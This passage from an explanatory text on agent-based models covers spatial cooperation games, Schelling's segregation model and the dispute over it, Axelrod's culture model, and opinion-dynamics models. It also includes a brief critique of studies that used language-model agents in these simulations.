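Cooperation survives these changes much better when temptation is lower. The textbook combines them all at *b* = 1.3, with 5% noise, no self-play, one-at-a-time updating and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection. Starting from 25%, the share of cooperators rises above 50%. A cooperator on a straight front now scores 5, against the defector's 4.4. A lone cooperator one cell ahead of the front can also hold its position, because its highest-scoring cooperating neighbour scores 6 and its highest-scoring defecting neighbour scores 5.6.

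A single value of *b* can still be an exception. Without self-play, Roca and colleagues found that the share of cooperators at exactly 1.4 differs from the shares at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At 1.4, a defector at the corner of a 3×3 block scores exactly 7, the same as a cooperator diagonally opposite it, so the outcome depends on a tie. A modeller who tried only round numbers could mistake the result at 1.4 for a typical one.

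### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, clearing the road is worth *B* to each of two drivers and takes labour valued at *c*, with *B* greater than *c*. Two diggers split the labour, and a lone digger does all of it. With *B* = 4 and *c* = 2, two diggers get 3 each, a lone digger gets 2, a driver who leaves the work to the other gets 4, and two drivers who both refuse get 0. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other.

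In a well-mixed population with a share *x* of cooperators, a cooperator earns *x*(*B* − *c*/2) + (1 − *x*)(*B* − *c*) on average and a defector earns *xB*. These payoffs are equal when *x* = 1 − *r*, where *r* = *c*/(2*B* − *c*). In the example, *r* is one third, so two thirds of the population cooperate. If the share of cooperators rises above that, defectors earn more and the share falls again.

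A lattice often lowers this share. Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that, on a square lattice with eight neighbours and the replicator rule, cooperation was above the well-mixed level of 1 − *r* when *r* was low, but below it when *r* was medium or high.

The clusters of cooperators also differ from those in the prisoner's dilemma. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, shows small, filament-like clusters and explains them by the advantage of doing the opposite of one's neighbours. With the example payoffs, a lone defector inside a solid block of cooperators collects 32, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators collects 24, so solid blocks develop holes. A cooperator at the tip of a line, with one cooperating neighbour and seven defecting ones, collects 3 + 14 = 17. The defectors it touches collect at most 12, so the line can grow into the surrounding defectors. With Nowak and May's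 payoffs, the same cooperator would earn nothing from its seven defecting neighbours, so cooperators in thin lines would do poorly.

Roca and colleagues explain why the total falls. A player's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its own neighbours. If cooperators still cluster somewhat, this local share is higher than the share in the whole population. The two strategies earn the same when the *local* share reaches 1 − *r*, so the share in the whole population is then below 1 − *r*.

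Changing the copying rule can reverse the result. In 1996 Killingback and Doebeli found the opposite result with players who copy their best neighbour. Roca and colleagues obtained both results by switching between that rule and the replicator rule, which resolves the apparent contradiction. In 2005 Sysi-Aho and colleagues used players who choose the best reply to their neighbours' current moves. Cooperation again rose in one part of the range of *r* and fell in the other, but the two parts were swapped compared with Hauert and Doebeli's result.

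The timing of updates can also reverse the effect of spatial structure on cooperation. In another EvoLudo simulation, each player has its own probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move. With payoffs that sustain an average probability of 30% in a well-mixed population, the average on the lattice is about 10% if players update synchronously. If they update asynchronously, the lattice promotes cooperation.

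Roca and colleagues found that clusters help cooperation most reliably in a third game, the stag hunt, in which it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Clusters helped under every copying rule they compared, though only slightly under some.

### Who dies first

Many biological models keep the population the same size by having one individual reproduce and another die, with no step in which players compare scores. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that the order of the birth and the death can decide whether selection favours cooperation.

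In this game, a cooperator pays a cost *c* for each of its *k* neighbours and each neighbour receives a benefit *B*, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. In the death-first version, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with higher payoffs giving better chances. In the birth-first version, individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Selection favours cooperation in the death-first version if *B*/*c* is greater than *k*, but never in the birth-first version, however large the benefit.

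The result depends on who competes with whom. Offspring settle next to their parents, so on a large network where everyone has *k* neighbours, each of a cooperator's other neighbours is more likely to be a cooperator than each of a defector's. The difference in probability is 1/(*k* − 1).

When an individual dies, a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place compete for it. Each has *k* − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average (*k* − 1) × 1/(*k* − 1) = 1 more cooperating neighbour than the defector. The cooperator therefore gains an extra *B* but loses *kc* by cooperating, so the average difference between its payoff and the defector's is *B* − *kc*.

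When birth comes first, the boundary between the strategies moves only if a cooperator replaces an adjacent defector or the reverse, so the two competitors are now neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. The benefits cancel and only the cost remains, so the cooperator's payoff is *kc* lower than the defector's.

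With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the average lead of a cooperator is as follows.

| | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Death first | 5 − 4 = +1 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Birth first | −4 | −8 |

Doubling the number of neighbours is therefore enough to turn selection against cooperation in the death-first version. If the copying rule is changed slightly, so that a random individual doesn't die but reconsiders its strategy and may keep it, the ratio must exceed *k* + 2. A ratio of 5 is then too low for cooperation even with four neighbours.

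These results assume weak selection, meaning that the game only slightly affects reproduction. An individual's fitness is 1 − *w* + *w* × payoff, with *w* close to 0. Durrett (2012), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, notes that "weak" usually means a *w* of the order of 1/*N* in a population of *N*. "Favoured" means only that a single cooperator's descendants have a better chance of taking over the population than 1/*N*, the chance they would have if payoffs had no effect. The rule doesn't predict what share of a population will cooperate.

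It also can't be carried over to Nowak and May's automaton, where even the smallest difference in score decides who gets copied. Roca and colleagues varied the strength of selection under a probabilistic copying rule and found that, as selection weakened, outcomes on the lattice came closer to those in an unstructured population.

### Stating a claim about spatial cooperation

The claim that space promotes cooperation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the timing, the copying rule, the noise and the game, as well as the neighbourhood and the strength of selection where these matter. Another modeller can check, for example, the claim that about 32% of players cooperate at *b* = 1.85 when they update together, copy the best neighbour without error and also play against themselves. Roca and colleagues doubt that any general law will cover a wide range of practical cases, and recommend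 modelling the particular game, population structure and copying process closely.

*A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* observes that authors often use asynchronous updating without mentioning it. Readers then can't tell whether two simulations give different results because of the theory being tested or because of the order in which the program updates the cells.

Some later models make timing part of the players' behaviour. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2012), players keep their strategy while their payoff satisfies them and otherwise try to copy a neighbour, so the timing depends on their payoff rather than on a clock or a random draw. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) studies repeated games in which players respond to past encounters but need not act at the same moment.

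## How do mild local preferences produce segregated neighbourhoods and separate cultures?

In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move but stay in the same group, unlike players in the grid games, who stayed in place and changed their strategy when they did badly. Schelling presented the model in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and in the article *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He wanted to know how much separation individual choices could cause on their own. According to Bruch and Mare's *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), he had noticed that every Chicago neighbourhood that was between 25% and 75% nonwhite in 1940 became entirely nonwhite over the next ten years.

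### One household's move

Each cell of the grid is empty or holds one household, and each household belongs to one of two groups, red or blue. A household is satisfied if at least a minimum share of its neighbours belong to its own group. Schelling set this minimum at one half. Dissatisfied households move to empty cells where they would be satisfied, and the moves continue until every household is satisfied or none of the dissatisfied ones can find such a cell. Schelling's grid had 13 by 16 cells and 138 households, so about a third of the cells were empty.

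A red household has three red neighbours, four blue neighbours and one empty cell beside it. Its share of like neighbours is 3/7, or 43%, so it wants to leave. It finds an empty cell with four red neighbours and two blue ones, a share of 67%, and moves there. The move changes the share of like neighbours for its old and new neighbours. It might affect four of them as follows.

| Neighbour | Like neighbours before | Like neighbours after | Result |
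|---|---|---|---|
| Red, old address | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | now dissatisfied |
| Blue, old address | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | now satisfied |
| Red, new address | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | now satisfied |
| Blue, new address | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | now dissatisfied |

One move has given two other households a reason to leave. Zhang (2004) describes such effects as externalities that induce other people to move. The next moves separate the groups further, because a red household leaves an area that is losing reds and a blue household leaves an area that is gaining them. Nothing in the model reverses this, since no household objects to having too many neighbours of its own group. The first household required half and got two thirds, and the city as a whole ends up far more segregated than any resident required. Even a minimum of about one third is enough to segregate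 a randomly mixed grid.

A map of a segregated city therefore can't show whether its residents wanted segregation, just as a queue in Jansson's restaurant example doesn't show that the food is good. Schelling concluded that we usually can't infer individual motives from aggregate patterns, and named other causes of segregation, such as the practices of organisations. Bruch and Mare likewise point to what people can afford and to discrimination by estate agents and lenders. The online notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

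### A sharp threshold or a gradual preference

Households in Schelling's model care only whether at least 50% of their neighbours are like them, so 49% is no better than none and 100% is no better than 50%. The sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare asked whether segregation depends on this sharp threshold.

They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15% of them empty, with equal numbers of black and white households spread evenly at the start. A household's neighbourhood was the 24 dwellings around it. At each step, one randomly chosen household compared its own neighbourhood with those around every empty dwelling. It then chose where to live, with the probability of each place proportional to e^(strength × appeal). Appeal depended on the share of neighbours of the same race, and strength was the weight of that appeal relative to everything else that might affect the choice.

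Bruch and Mare varied how a neighbourhood's appeal to a resident depends on the share of neighbours who are like that resident. With a threshold, appeal is 1 if the share is at least half and 0 otherwise. With a linear preference, appeal equals the share. They also tried a staircase, in which appeal rises in ten steps. They measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix as the city and 1 when no district is mixed. After a million simulation steps, the threshold had produced high segregation and the staircase an intermediate level, but with the linear preference the index levelled off at about 0.1.

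Bruch and Mare explained the difference by what happens after an unusual move. If a white household moves into a mostly black area, a linear preference makes the area slightly more attractive to the next white household, so one move can lead to more. With a threshold, a few arrivals change nothing unless they raise the white share to one half. They also examined surveys from Detroit, in which white respondents' willingness to move into an area fell gradually as its black share rose. In 1976, about 71% would have moved into an area that was 7% black, half into one that was 21% black, 26% into one that was 36% black and 16% into one that was 57% black. Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone might not account for the segregation of American cities.

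The survey evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gradual decline across a group doesn't show that each member responds gradually. A hundred people, each with a sharp threshold at a different level, would produce the same gradual decline.

*Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008), a comment by Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy published in the American Journal of Sociology in 2009, identified a more serious problem with the simulation. They rebuilt the same city and varied both the shape of the preference and its strength, from 0 to 55. They argued that the linear preference had kept the city mixed only where it was so weak that chance outweighed it. The table illustrates this with the odds, calculated from the probability formula, that a household picks a particular neighbourhood with 60% like neighbours over one with 40%.

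| Strength | Threshold | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 55 | about 8 × 10²³ to 1 | about 60,000 to 1 |

At a strength of 1, a household with a linear preference barely distinguishes between the two. In Van de Rijt and colleagues' runs, this was the only strength above 0 at which the linear preference prevented segregation, with an index below 0.16. At strengths above 5, it produced more segregation than the threshold preference did.

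In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare admitted an error in their computer code. Their corrected runs matched their critics' results, and the preferences from the Detroit survey now produced high segregation. They still argued that the shape of the preference matters. When the preference strength is below about 5, a threshold preference produces more segregation than a linear one. Above that, both lead to high segregation, but the linear preference reaches it sooner. A household with a linear preference and 60% like neighbours is still attracted to an area with 80%, whereas one with a threshold preference is indifferent between them.

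They also objected that the critics had stopped too early. With 212,500 households, a million steps gives each one fewer than five chances to move on average. At a strength of 55, segregation under the linear preference reached its maximum after about 3 million steps, while segregation under the threshold was still catching up over 20 million. The critics' finding that strong linear preferences segregate a city *more* than thresholds is therefore about speed rather than the final level. But the critics were right on the larger point that replacing a threshold with a smooth preference removes segregation only if the preference is weak.

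### Residents who want a mix

Van de Rijt and colleagues then gave everyone a preference for diversity. In the linear version, appeal rises from 0 with no like neighbours to 1 at exactly half, then falls to 0.25 when all neighbours are alike. The city still segregated when the preference was strong, because households slightly favoured their own group. An area with 60% like neighbours has an appeal of 0.85 and one with 40% has 0.80. At a preference strength of 55, this gap makes a household about 16 times as likely to choose the first area. The result no longer holds if the appeal of an all-alike area is reduced towards zero.

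The city stayed mixed when preferences were flat, meaning that households were equally satisfied with any share of neighbours from their own group between a quarter and three quarters. Within that range, one household's move gives its neighbours no reason to follow. A threshold can therefore protect integration as well as destroy it.

Bruch and Mare considered the sharp peak at one half unrealistic, and the Detroit survey gives them some support. At least 85% of black respondents in 1992 were willing to live in areas anywhere from 29% to 86% white. The index stayed near 0.1 when Bruch and Mare gave every household these preferences, but became very high when they gave every household the white respondents' preferences. The two sides disagreed about whether there was a paradox, but both sets of simulations suggest that a mixed city is stable if its residents accept a wide range of mixtures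 and unstable if they all look for the same ideal one.

### How cultures freeze apart

In the culture model that Axelrod published in 1997, nobody moves, and the differences between neighbours can disappear. Each agent on a square grid has a culture, which is a list of *F* features, such as language or religion. Each feature has one of *q* possible traits. Traits are labels without an order, so two agents can't meet halfway as they can in models where people average their opinions. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Global culture*, state the rules as a loop:

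1. Pick two neighbouring agents at random.
2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree.
3. If they interact, one of them copies the other's trait on one feature where they differ.

Suppose *F* is 5 and two neighbours have the cultures 3-1-4-2-5 and 3-1-2-2-1. They agree on the first, second and fourth features, so they interact with a probability of 60%. If they do, one copies a differing trait from the other and they agree on four features, which raises the probability to 80%. One more interaction makes them identical.

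Agreement can also disappear. Suppose an agent, Ben, agrees with his left neighbour, Ann, only on the first feature, and with his right neighbour, Carl, on three others. If Ben copies Carl's trait on the first feature, he no longer agrees with Ann on anything. He and Ann then cannot interact unless another neighbour passes one of them a trait that the other has. Neighbours who agree on some features but not all can always interact again, so the grid stops changing only when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing. *Bridging Computational Social Science and Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as bistable dynamics, in which intermediate levels of similarity cannot last.

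Axelrod called this outcome global polarisation, although the grid is fragmented into many cultures rather than split into two camps. Whether it happens depends heavily on *q*. Two neighbours with random cultures start with nothing in common with probability (1 − 1/*q*)^*F*, which for ten features is 35% at *q* = 10 and 82% at *q* = 50. On a grid of 2,500 agents with ten features, Klemm and colleagues found a transition at a *q* of about 50, below which a single culture takes over most of the grid and above which many small regions remain.

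### Rare random changes

Axelrod had suggested studying cultural drift, in which traits sometimes change spontaneously. Klemm and colleagues did this on a grid of 10,000 agents with *F* = 10 and *q* = 60, enough traits for the model to stop while different cultures remained. Each time the model stopped, they changed one trait of one agent at random and let it run again. The largest region usually grew with each cycle, and eventually the whole grid shared one culture.

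A single change can restart interaction between two regions that disagree on all ten features. If an agent at the border happens to acquire one of the other side's traits, it has a 10% chance of interacting with its neighbour there. Usually the agents on its own side change it back, but sometimes the border shifts.

For agents in a row, Klemm and colleagues proved that frozen diversity is only metastable, so a disturbance can end it. The proof uses the total number of agreements between neighbours. An agent that copies from its right-hand neighbour gains one agreement on that side and loses at most one on the other, so the total never falls, and it is highest when all agents are identical. For the square grid, they have only extensive simulations.

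They then let random changes occur while the model was running. A grid of *N* agents needs about *N* ln *N* steps to smooth out one change, or roughly 20,000 steps for 2,500 agents. If changes are much rarer than that, one culture prevails whatever the value of *q*, though over long periods the grid jumps from one shared culture to another. If changes are more frequent, they accumulate faster than copying can remove them, and the grid returns to a mix of cultures that keeps changing.

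Larger populations need more steps to smooth out a change, so a lower rate of change is enough to keep them diverse. *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* shows that, in the limit of very large systems, many cultures persist at any rate of change above zero.

Two further results limit what the model can explain. When Klemm and colleagues replaced all of an agent's traits at once instead of one, diversity survived if *q* was high enough, so the kind of disturbance matters as well as its frequency. They also removed Axelrod's central assumption, that similar agents interact more often, and let every agent copy regardless of similarity. This hardly changed the size of the largest region when random single-trait changes were present, although the assumption does explain why diversity freezes without them.

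### Language models as neighbours

Recent versions of both models replace some or all of the written rules with language models. In *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), language models decide the interactions in Axelrod's model on a 10-by-10 grid, with five features and five possible traits for each feature. Neighbours became more alike while the grid as a whole stayed diverse. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) used the same dimensions for three runs of 100 rounds. The number of distinct cultures fell from about 100 to about 65 and then stabilised, and the share of clusters with four or more agents rose from 0% to 38%.

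Both works present this as a reproduction of Axelrod's result, but 65 cultures among 100 agents is probably far more than his rules would leave. With five features and five traits, about 67% of neighbouring pairs start with at least one trait in common, compared with only 18% at the transition that Klemm and colleagues found. These grids should therefore be well within the range where one culture spreads. The language models may have copied their neighbours less readily than Axelrod's agents, or 100 rounds may have been too few. Counting the neighbouring pairs that still agreed on some features but not all would help to distinguish these explanations, because such pairs can still change under Axelrod's rules.

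*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) used a variant of Schelling's model in which all the agents within a simulation were alike, and it leaves a comparison with human participants to future work. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, made a much smaller change by having a language model count the similar neighbours of one household. The grid was 20 by 20, and the minimum share of similar neighbours was 70%. The language model read a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and decided whether that neighbour was similar. The program still decided whether the household was satisfied and where it moved.

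The share of satisfied households rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps, with or without the language model. This is weak evidence that language models can replace the rule, because one household could have miscounted every time without noticeably changing the result. The grid holds about 320 households, so each contributes about 0.3% to the average, while Blando and colleagues allowed confidence intervals up to 10 percentage points wide.

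Separate tests of the counting step are more informative. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, misclassified the sentence "The sky is beautiful" in every trial. The 2-billion-parameter model got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made no mistakes. Using the 4-billion-parameter model for just one household increased the time for 20 simulations from about 2 seconds to 8,917 seconds. If all 320 households had used it in turn, the same analysis would have taken about 33 days.

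## When do agents that adjust to one another's opinions agree, and when do they split into camps?

In Axelrod's culture model, neighbours with nothing in common stop influencing each other, so different cultures can persist side by side. Simpler models of opinion change have no such cut-off, and their agents nearly always end up agreeing. *Modeling the power of polarization* (Waldrop, 2021) recounts how the psychologist Robert Abelson kept getting this result. In 1964 he asked "what on earth one must assume" to obtain a community divided into two camps.

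### Copying a neighbour and following the majority

In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions, A or B. In each step, a randomly chosen agent *i* copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour *j*, so *x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ⱼ(*t*). The chosen agent's chance of switching therefore equals the share of its neighbours who disagree with it.

If everyone can meet everyone, a switch from A to B is as likely as a switch from B to A, because both require picking one agent who holds A and one who holds B. The share of agents holding A, averaged over many runs, therefore stays where it started. But a finite population keeps changing until everyone agrees, so each run ends with everyone holding A or everyone holding B. If 70% of agents start with A, the average can stay at 70% only if A wins in 70% of the runs.

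When some agents have more contacts than others, the share of A stays constant on average if each agent is weighted by its number of contacts. Suppose one agent holds A and is the only contact of nine others, who all hold B. This agent has nine contacts and the others have one each, so it carries half the total weight. A therefore wins half the time, although only one agent in ten starts with it.

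In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the physics literature, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that the time to consensus is roughly proportional to the population size *N* in a well-mixed population and to *N* ln *N* on a square grid. On an infinite three-dimensional grid, both opinions persist for ever.

Under the local majority rule, an agent looks at all its neighbours instead of one. If the opinions are +1 and −1, its next opinion is the sign of the sum of its neighbours' opinions. As the first section showed, this rule usually freezes a population on a ring into blocks of agents with the same opinion. Serge Galam, and independently Krapivsky and Redner, studied a version without fixed neighbourhoods, in which agents meet in random groups and every member adopts the group's majority opinion.

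When agents meet in groups of three, the share holding opinion A changes from *p* to *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) after one round, and the initial majority always wins in a large population. Groups of four can tie. Galam assumed that ties favour the status quo, so a proposed reform needs at least three votes and its share becomes *p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*). The table shows how support changes for a reform that starts at 70%.

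| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 70% | 78% | 88% | 96% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Groups of four | 70% | 65% | 57% | 42% | 20% | 3% |

In groups of four, the reform needs more than 77% support at the start to win.

A single formula covers both copying one neighbour and following the majority. An agent switches opinion with probability *x*^*q*, where *x* is the share of its neighbours who disagree with it. With *q* = 1, this is the voter model, in which an agent copies one randomly chosen neighbour. Values above 1 favour the majority, while values below 1 favour minorities, which lets both opinions last a long time. Starnini and colleagues point out that the experiments suggesting values below 1 typically involved people without strong prior opinions, while those suggesting values above 1 involved people who already had a view.

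### Why averaging leads to consensus

Many opinions are a matter of degree, such as what the speed limit should be. In the DeGroot model, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *a*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *a*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

The weights are fixed, none is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. An agent ignores anyone to whom it gives a weight of 0.

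An average can't be higher than the highest opinion in it or lower than the lowest, so the range of opinions never widens. If the agent with the highest opinion gives any weight to a lower one, its opinion falls. On a connected network, this influence eventually reaches every agent, and the range shrinks towards a single point.

The one exception is a pair of agents who each put all their weight on the other. If they start at 0 and 1, they swap opinions for ever. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, state that a group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two agents draw on at least one starting opinion in common. The swapping pair never meets this condition, but it would if either agent gave some weight to its own opinion.

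Consensus can still take a long time. If two agents each put 99% of the weight on their own opinion and 1% on the other's, the gap between their opinions shrinks by 2% per round and takes about 35 rounds to halve. A group that is divided at one moment may therefore still be moving toward agreement.

### Averaging only with similar opinions

Bounded confidence adds a limit *ε* to averaging, and agents ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by more than *ε*. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, notes that two groups presented such models independently in 2000. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, all agents update at once:

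*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = the average of all *x*ⱼ(*t*) for which |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≤ *ε*

Each agent includes itself in the average. The table applies the rule to five agents with two values of *ε*.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| *ε* = 0.25, from step 1 on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *ε* = 0.35, step 1 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.9 |
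| *ε* = 0.35, step 2 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| *ε* = 0.35, step 3 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| *ε* = 0.35, step 4 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| *ε* = 0.35, step 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With *ε* = 0.25, agent 2 ignores agent 3 because their opinions are 0.3 apart. Agents 1 and 2 move to 0.1, agents 4 and 5 move to 0.9, and agent 3 stays at 0.5. The remaining gaps of 0.4 are larger than *ε*, so the three groups stay apart. With *ε* = 0.35, agents 2 and 4 move towards the middle, and agents 1 and 5 follow them. By step 2, agents 1 and 5 are within 0.35 of agent 3 and include its opinion in their averages. By step 4, all five are within 0.25 of each other, so they all compute the same average.

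The outcome changes at *ε* = 0.3, the distance between agents 2 and 3. Without agent 3, the other four end in two camps at 0.1 and 0.9, even with *ε* = 0.35.

In large populations with random starting opinions between 0 and 1, the *ε* needed for consensus depends on the network. Starnini and colleagues put it at about 0.2 if each agent has a very large number of contacts, and 0.5 if the average number of contacts stays fixed as the population grows. They also describe the change from fragmentation to consensus as irregular, so raising *ε* slightly can sometimes leave the agents more divided.

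Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues had agents meet in random pairs. If two agents are within *ε* of each other, each moves a fraction *μ* of the way towards the other:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + *μ*[*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)], and the same for *j* with the roles reversed

This change prevents consensus among the five agents at *ε* = 0.35. Suppose *μ* is ½, so two agents who meet both move to the midpoint of their opinions. If agents 1 and 2 meet first, both move to 0.1, which is 0.4 away from agent 3. If agents 2 and 3 meet first, both move to 0.35, which is 0.45 away from agent 4. The other two possible first meetings are mirror images. Any first meeting therefore opens a gap wider than *ε*, and later averaging on either side can't close it.

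With *μ* = 0.1, no first meeting leaves a gap wider than 0.33, so everyone remains within reach. Starnini and colleagues report a similar effect in large populations. When opinions move slowly, agents with intermediate views keep them long enough to draw distant agents towards the centre. When opinions move fast, these intermediate views disappear and more agents end up in clusters at the extremes.

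In both versions, however, no agent becomes more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start, so bounded confidence can keep two camps apart but can't drive them further apart.

### Agents who never change

Disagreement also lasts if some agents, called zealots in the voter model, never change their opinion. If A and B have equal numbers of zealots, consensus is impossible and the share of A fluctuates around one half. Mobilia and colleagues found in 2007 that the size of these fluctuations depends on the number of zealots, not the number of voters, so a small committed group on each side can prevent a stable majority even in a very large population. Quadrupling the number of zealots halves the fluctuations.

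Agents can also be partly stubborn. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent gives a weight *g*ᵢ to its own starting opinion and the remaining 1 − *g*ᵢ to the usual weighted average. Hegselmann and Krause cite an example with four agents whose opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third agent never changes its opinion, and the others give their starting opinions weights between 0.2 and 0.3. If the others gave no weight to their starting opinions, all four would end at 75, because the third agent influences the others but ignores them.

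Agents can also become stubborn over time. In another of Hegselmann and Krause's examples, one agent never changes its opinion and the other gives that opinion less weight in each round. Starting from round 2, if the weight in round *t* is 1/*t*, the second agent's opinion still converges to the first's, but if the weight is 1/*t*², it moves only half of the way there.

Stubborn agents don't necessarily produce camps. Suppose five agents stand in a row. The two at the ends are stubborn and hold opinions of 0 and 1 from the start, while the three between them are flexible and average their neighbours' opinions. The flexible agents settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, an even spread. Camps appear if the network is already divided. Flexible agents who give 90% of their weight to the stubborn agent at 0 and 10% to the one at 1 end at 0.1, and those with the opposite weights end at 0.9.

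### How opinions become more extreme

In a model that Jager and Amblard published in 2005, agents move towards opinions close to their own, ignore those at intermediate distances, and move away from those farther away than a threshold *r*. In the last case, called repulsion, agent *i* updates its opinion *x*ᵢ in response to agent *j* by the rule *x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + *μ*[*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)].

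Suppose *r* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.25, and agents at 0.2 and 0.8 meet. They are 0.6 apart, so each moves 0.15 away from the other, to 0.05 and 0.95. Their next meeting would take them past the ends of the scale. Modellers usually prevent this by resetting such opinions to 0 or 1, so after two meetings the agents are as far apart as the scale allows.

Repulsion can also prevent a middle cluster from lasting. Cornacchia and colleagues showed in 2020 that if there is no intermediate distance at which agents ignore each other, a population can end only in consensus or in two camps. Clusters at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, can't stay frozen, because an agent at 0.5 moves whenever it meets anyone from the other two.

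Opinions can also reach opposite extremes without repulsion. In a 2013 model by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache, an agent's opinion is the average of the arguments it holds, where each argument for a proposal counts as +1 and each argument against it as −1. Two agents who each hold three arguments for and one against both have an opinion of 0.5. Averaging their opinions would change neither, but if one agent replaces its argument against with a new argument for the proposal that it heard from the other, its opinion rises to 1. When agents mostly talk to others with similar opinions, supporters keep giving each other arguments for the proposal, opponents keep giving each other arguments against it, and the population can split into two extreme camps.

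### What noise does

In the noisy voter model, agents sometimes switch opinions at random. Starnini and colleagues simulated 500 agents who could all meet each other. At a low rate of random switching (1/2000), the population was usually close to consensus and occasionally flipped from one opinion to the other. At a higher rate (1/50), about half the agents held each opinion.

In bounded-confidence models, small errors can have the opposite effect and bring separate clusters together. *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2015) states this result in its title. "Quasi" means the agents stay close together without agreeing exactly.

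For example, with *ε* = 0.25, the five agents freeze at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a small random error of at most *δ* is added to each opinion after every step, the clusters drift, and eventually two of them come within 0.25 of each other and merge. Splitting up again is much harder, because once all the agents share the same average, their errors put them at most 2*δ* apart. If 2*δ* is no more than *ε*, they all still include each other in their averages and compute a common average again in the next step.

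The frozen clusters are therefore metastable. The time to drift a given distance scales with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error makes merging take about four times as long. Large clusters also drift more slowly, because their members' errors partly cancel.

Other kinds of noise need not have this effect. In some models, agents occasionally adopt an entirely random opinion. Such an agent may land between two clusters and connect them, but it may also leave an existing cluster. If these random changes happen often, the population can't settle into consensus.

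### How strong is the evidence for repulsion?

Experiments give little support to repulsion, the simplest explanation for growing extremes. Takács and colleagues (2016) showed participants opinions at various distances from their own and recorded how their views changed. Participants moved towards the other opinion more often than away from it, and neither distance nor dislike of the source reliably drove them away. According to Starnini and colleagues, a follow-up by Keijzer and colleagues (2024) found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

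The best-known evidence for repulsion is a field experiment that the sociologist Christopher Bail led in 2018. His team paid more than 1,600 Republican and Democratic Twitter users to follow bots that showed tweets from figures in the opposing party. Bail told Waldrop that nobody became more moderate and that Republicans became significantly more conservative. This shows that exposure to the other side can backfire, but not that people generally move away from distant opinions. The tweets came from public figures, whereas agents in the models usually respond to one another.

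Face-to-face contact may work differently. Hobolt and colleagues (2024) had people in Britain discuss immigration policy over Zoom. In like-minded groups, opinions became more extreme and hostility between political camps grew, while in mixed groups hostility fell. The shift to more extreme opinions fits the exchange of one-sided arguments better than repulsion, since people in like-minded groups had few opponents to move away from.

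It is often impossible to tell from a single change of opinion which mechanism caused it. Suppose someone at −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 reads a message at −0.2 and moves to −0.6. The milder view may have repelled them, or they may have picked up another argument for the negative side.

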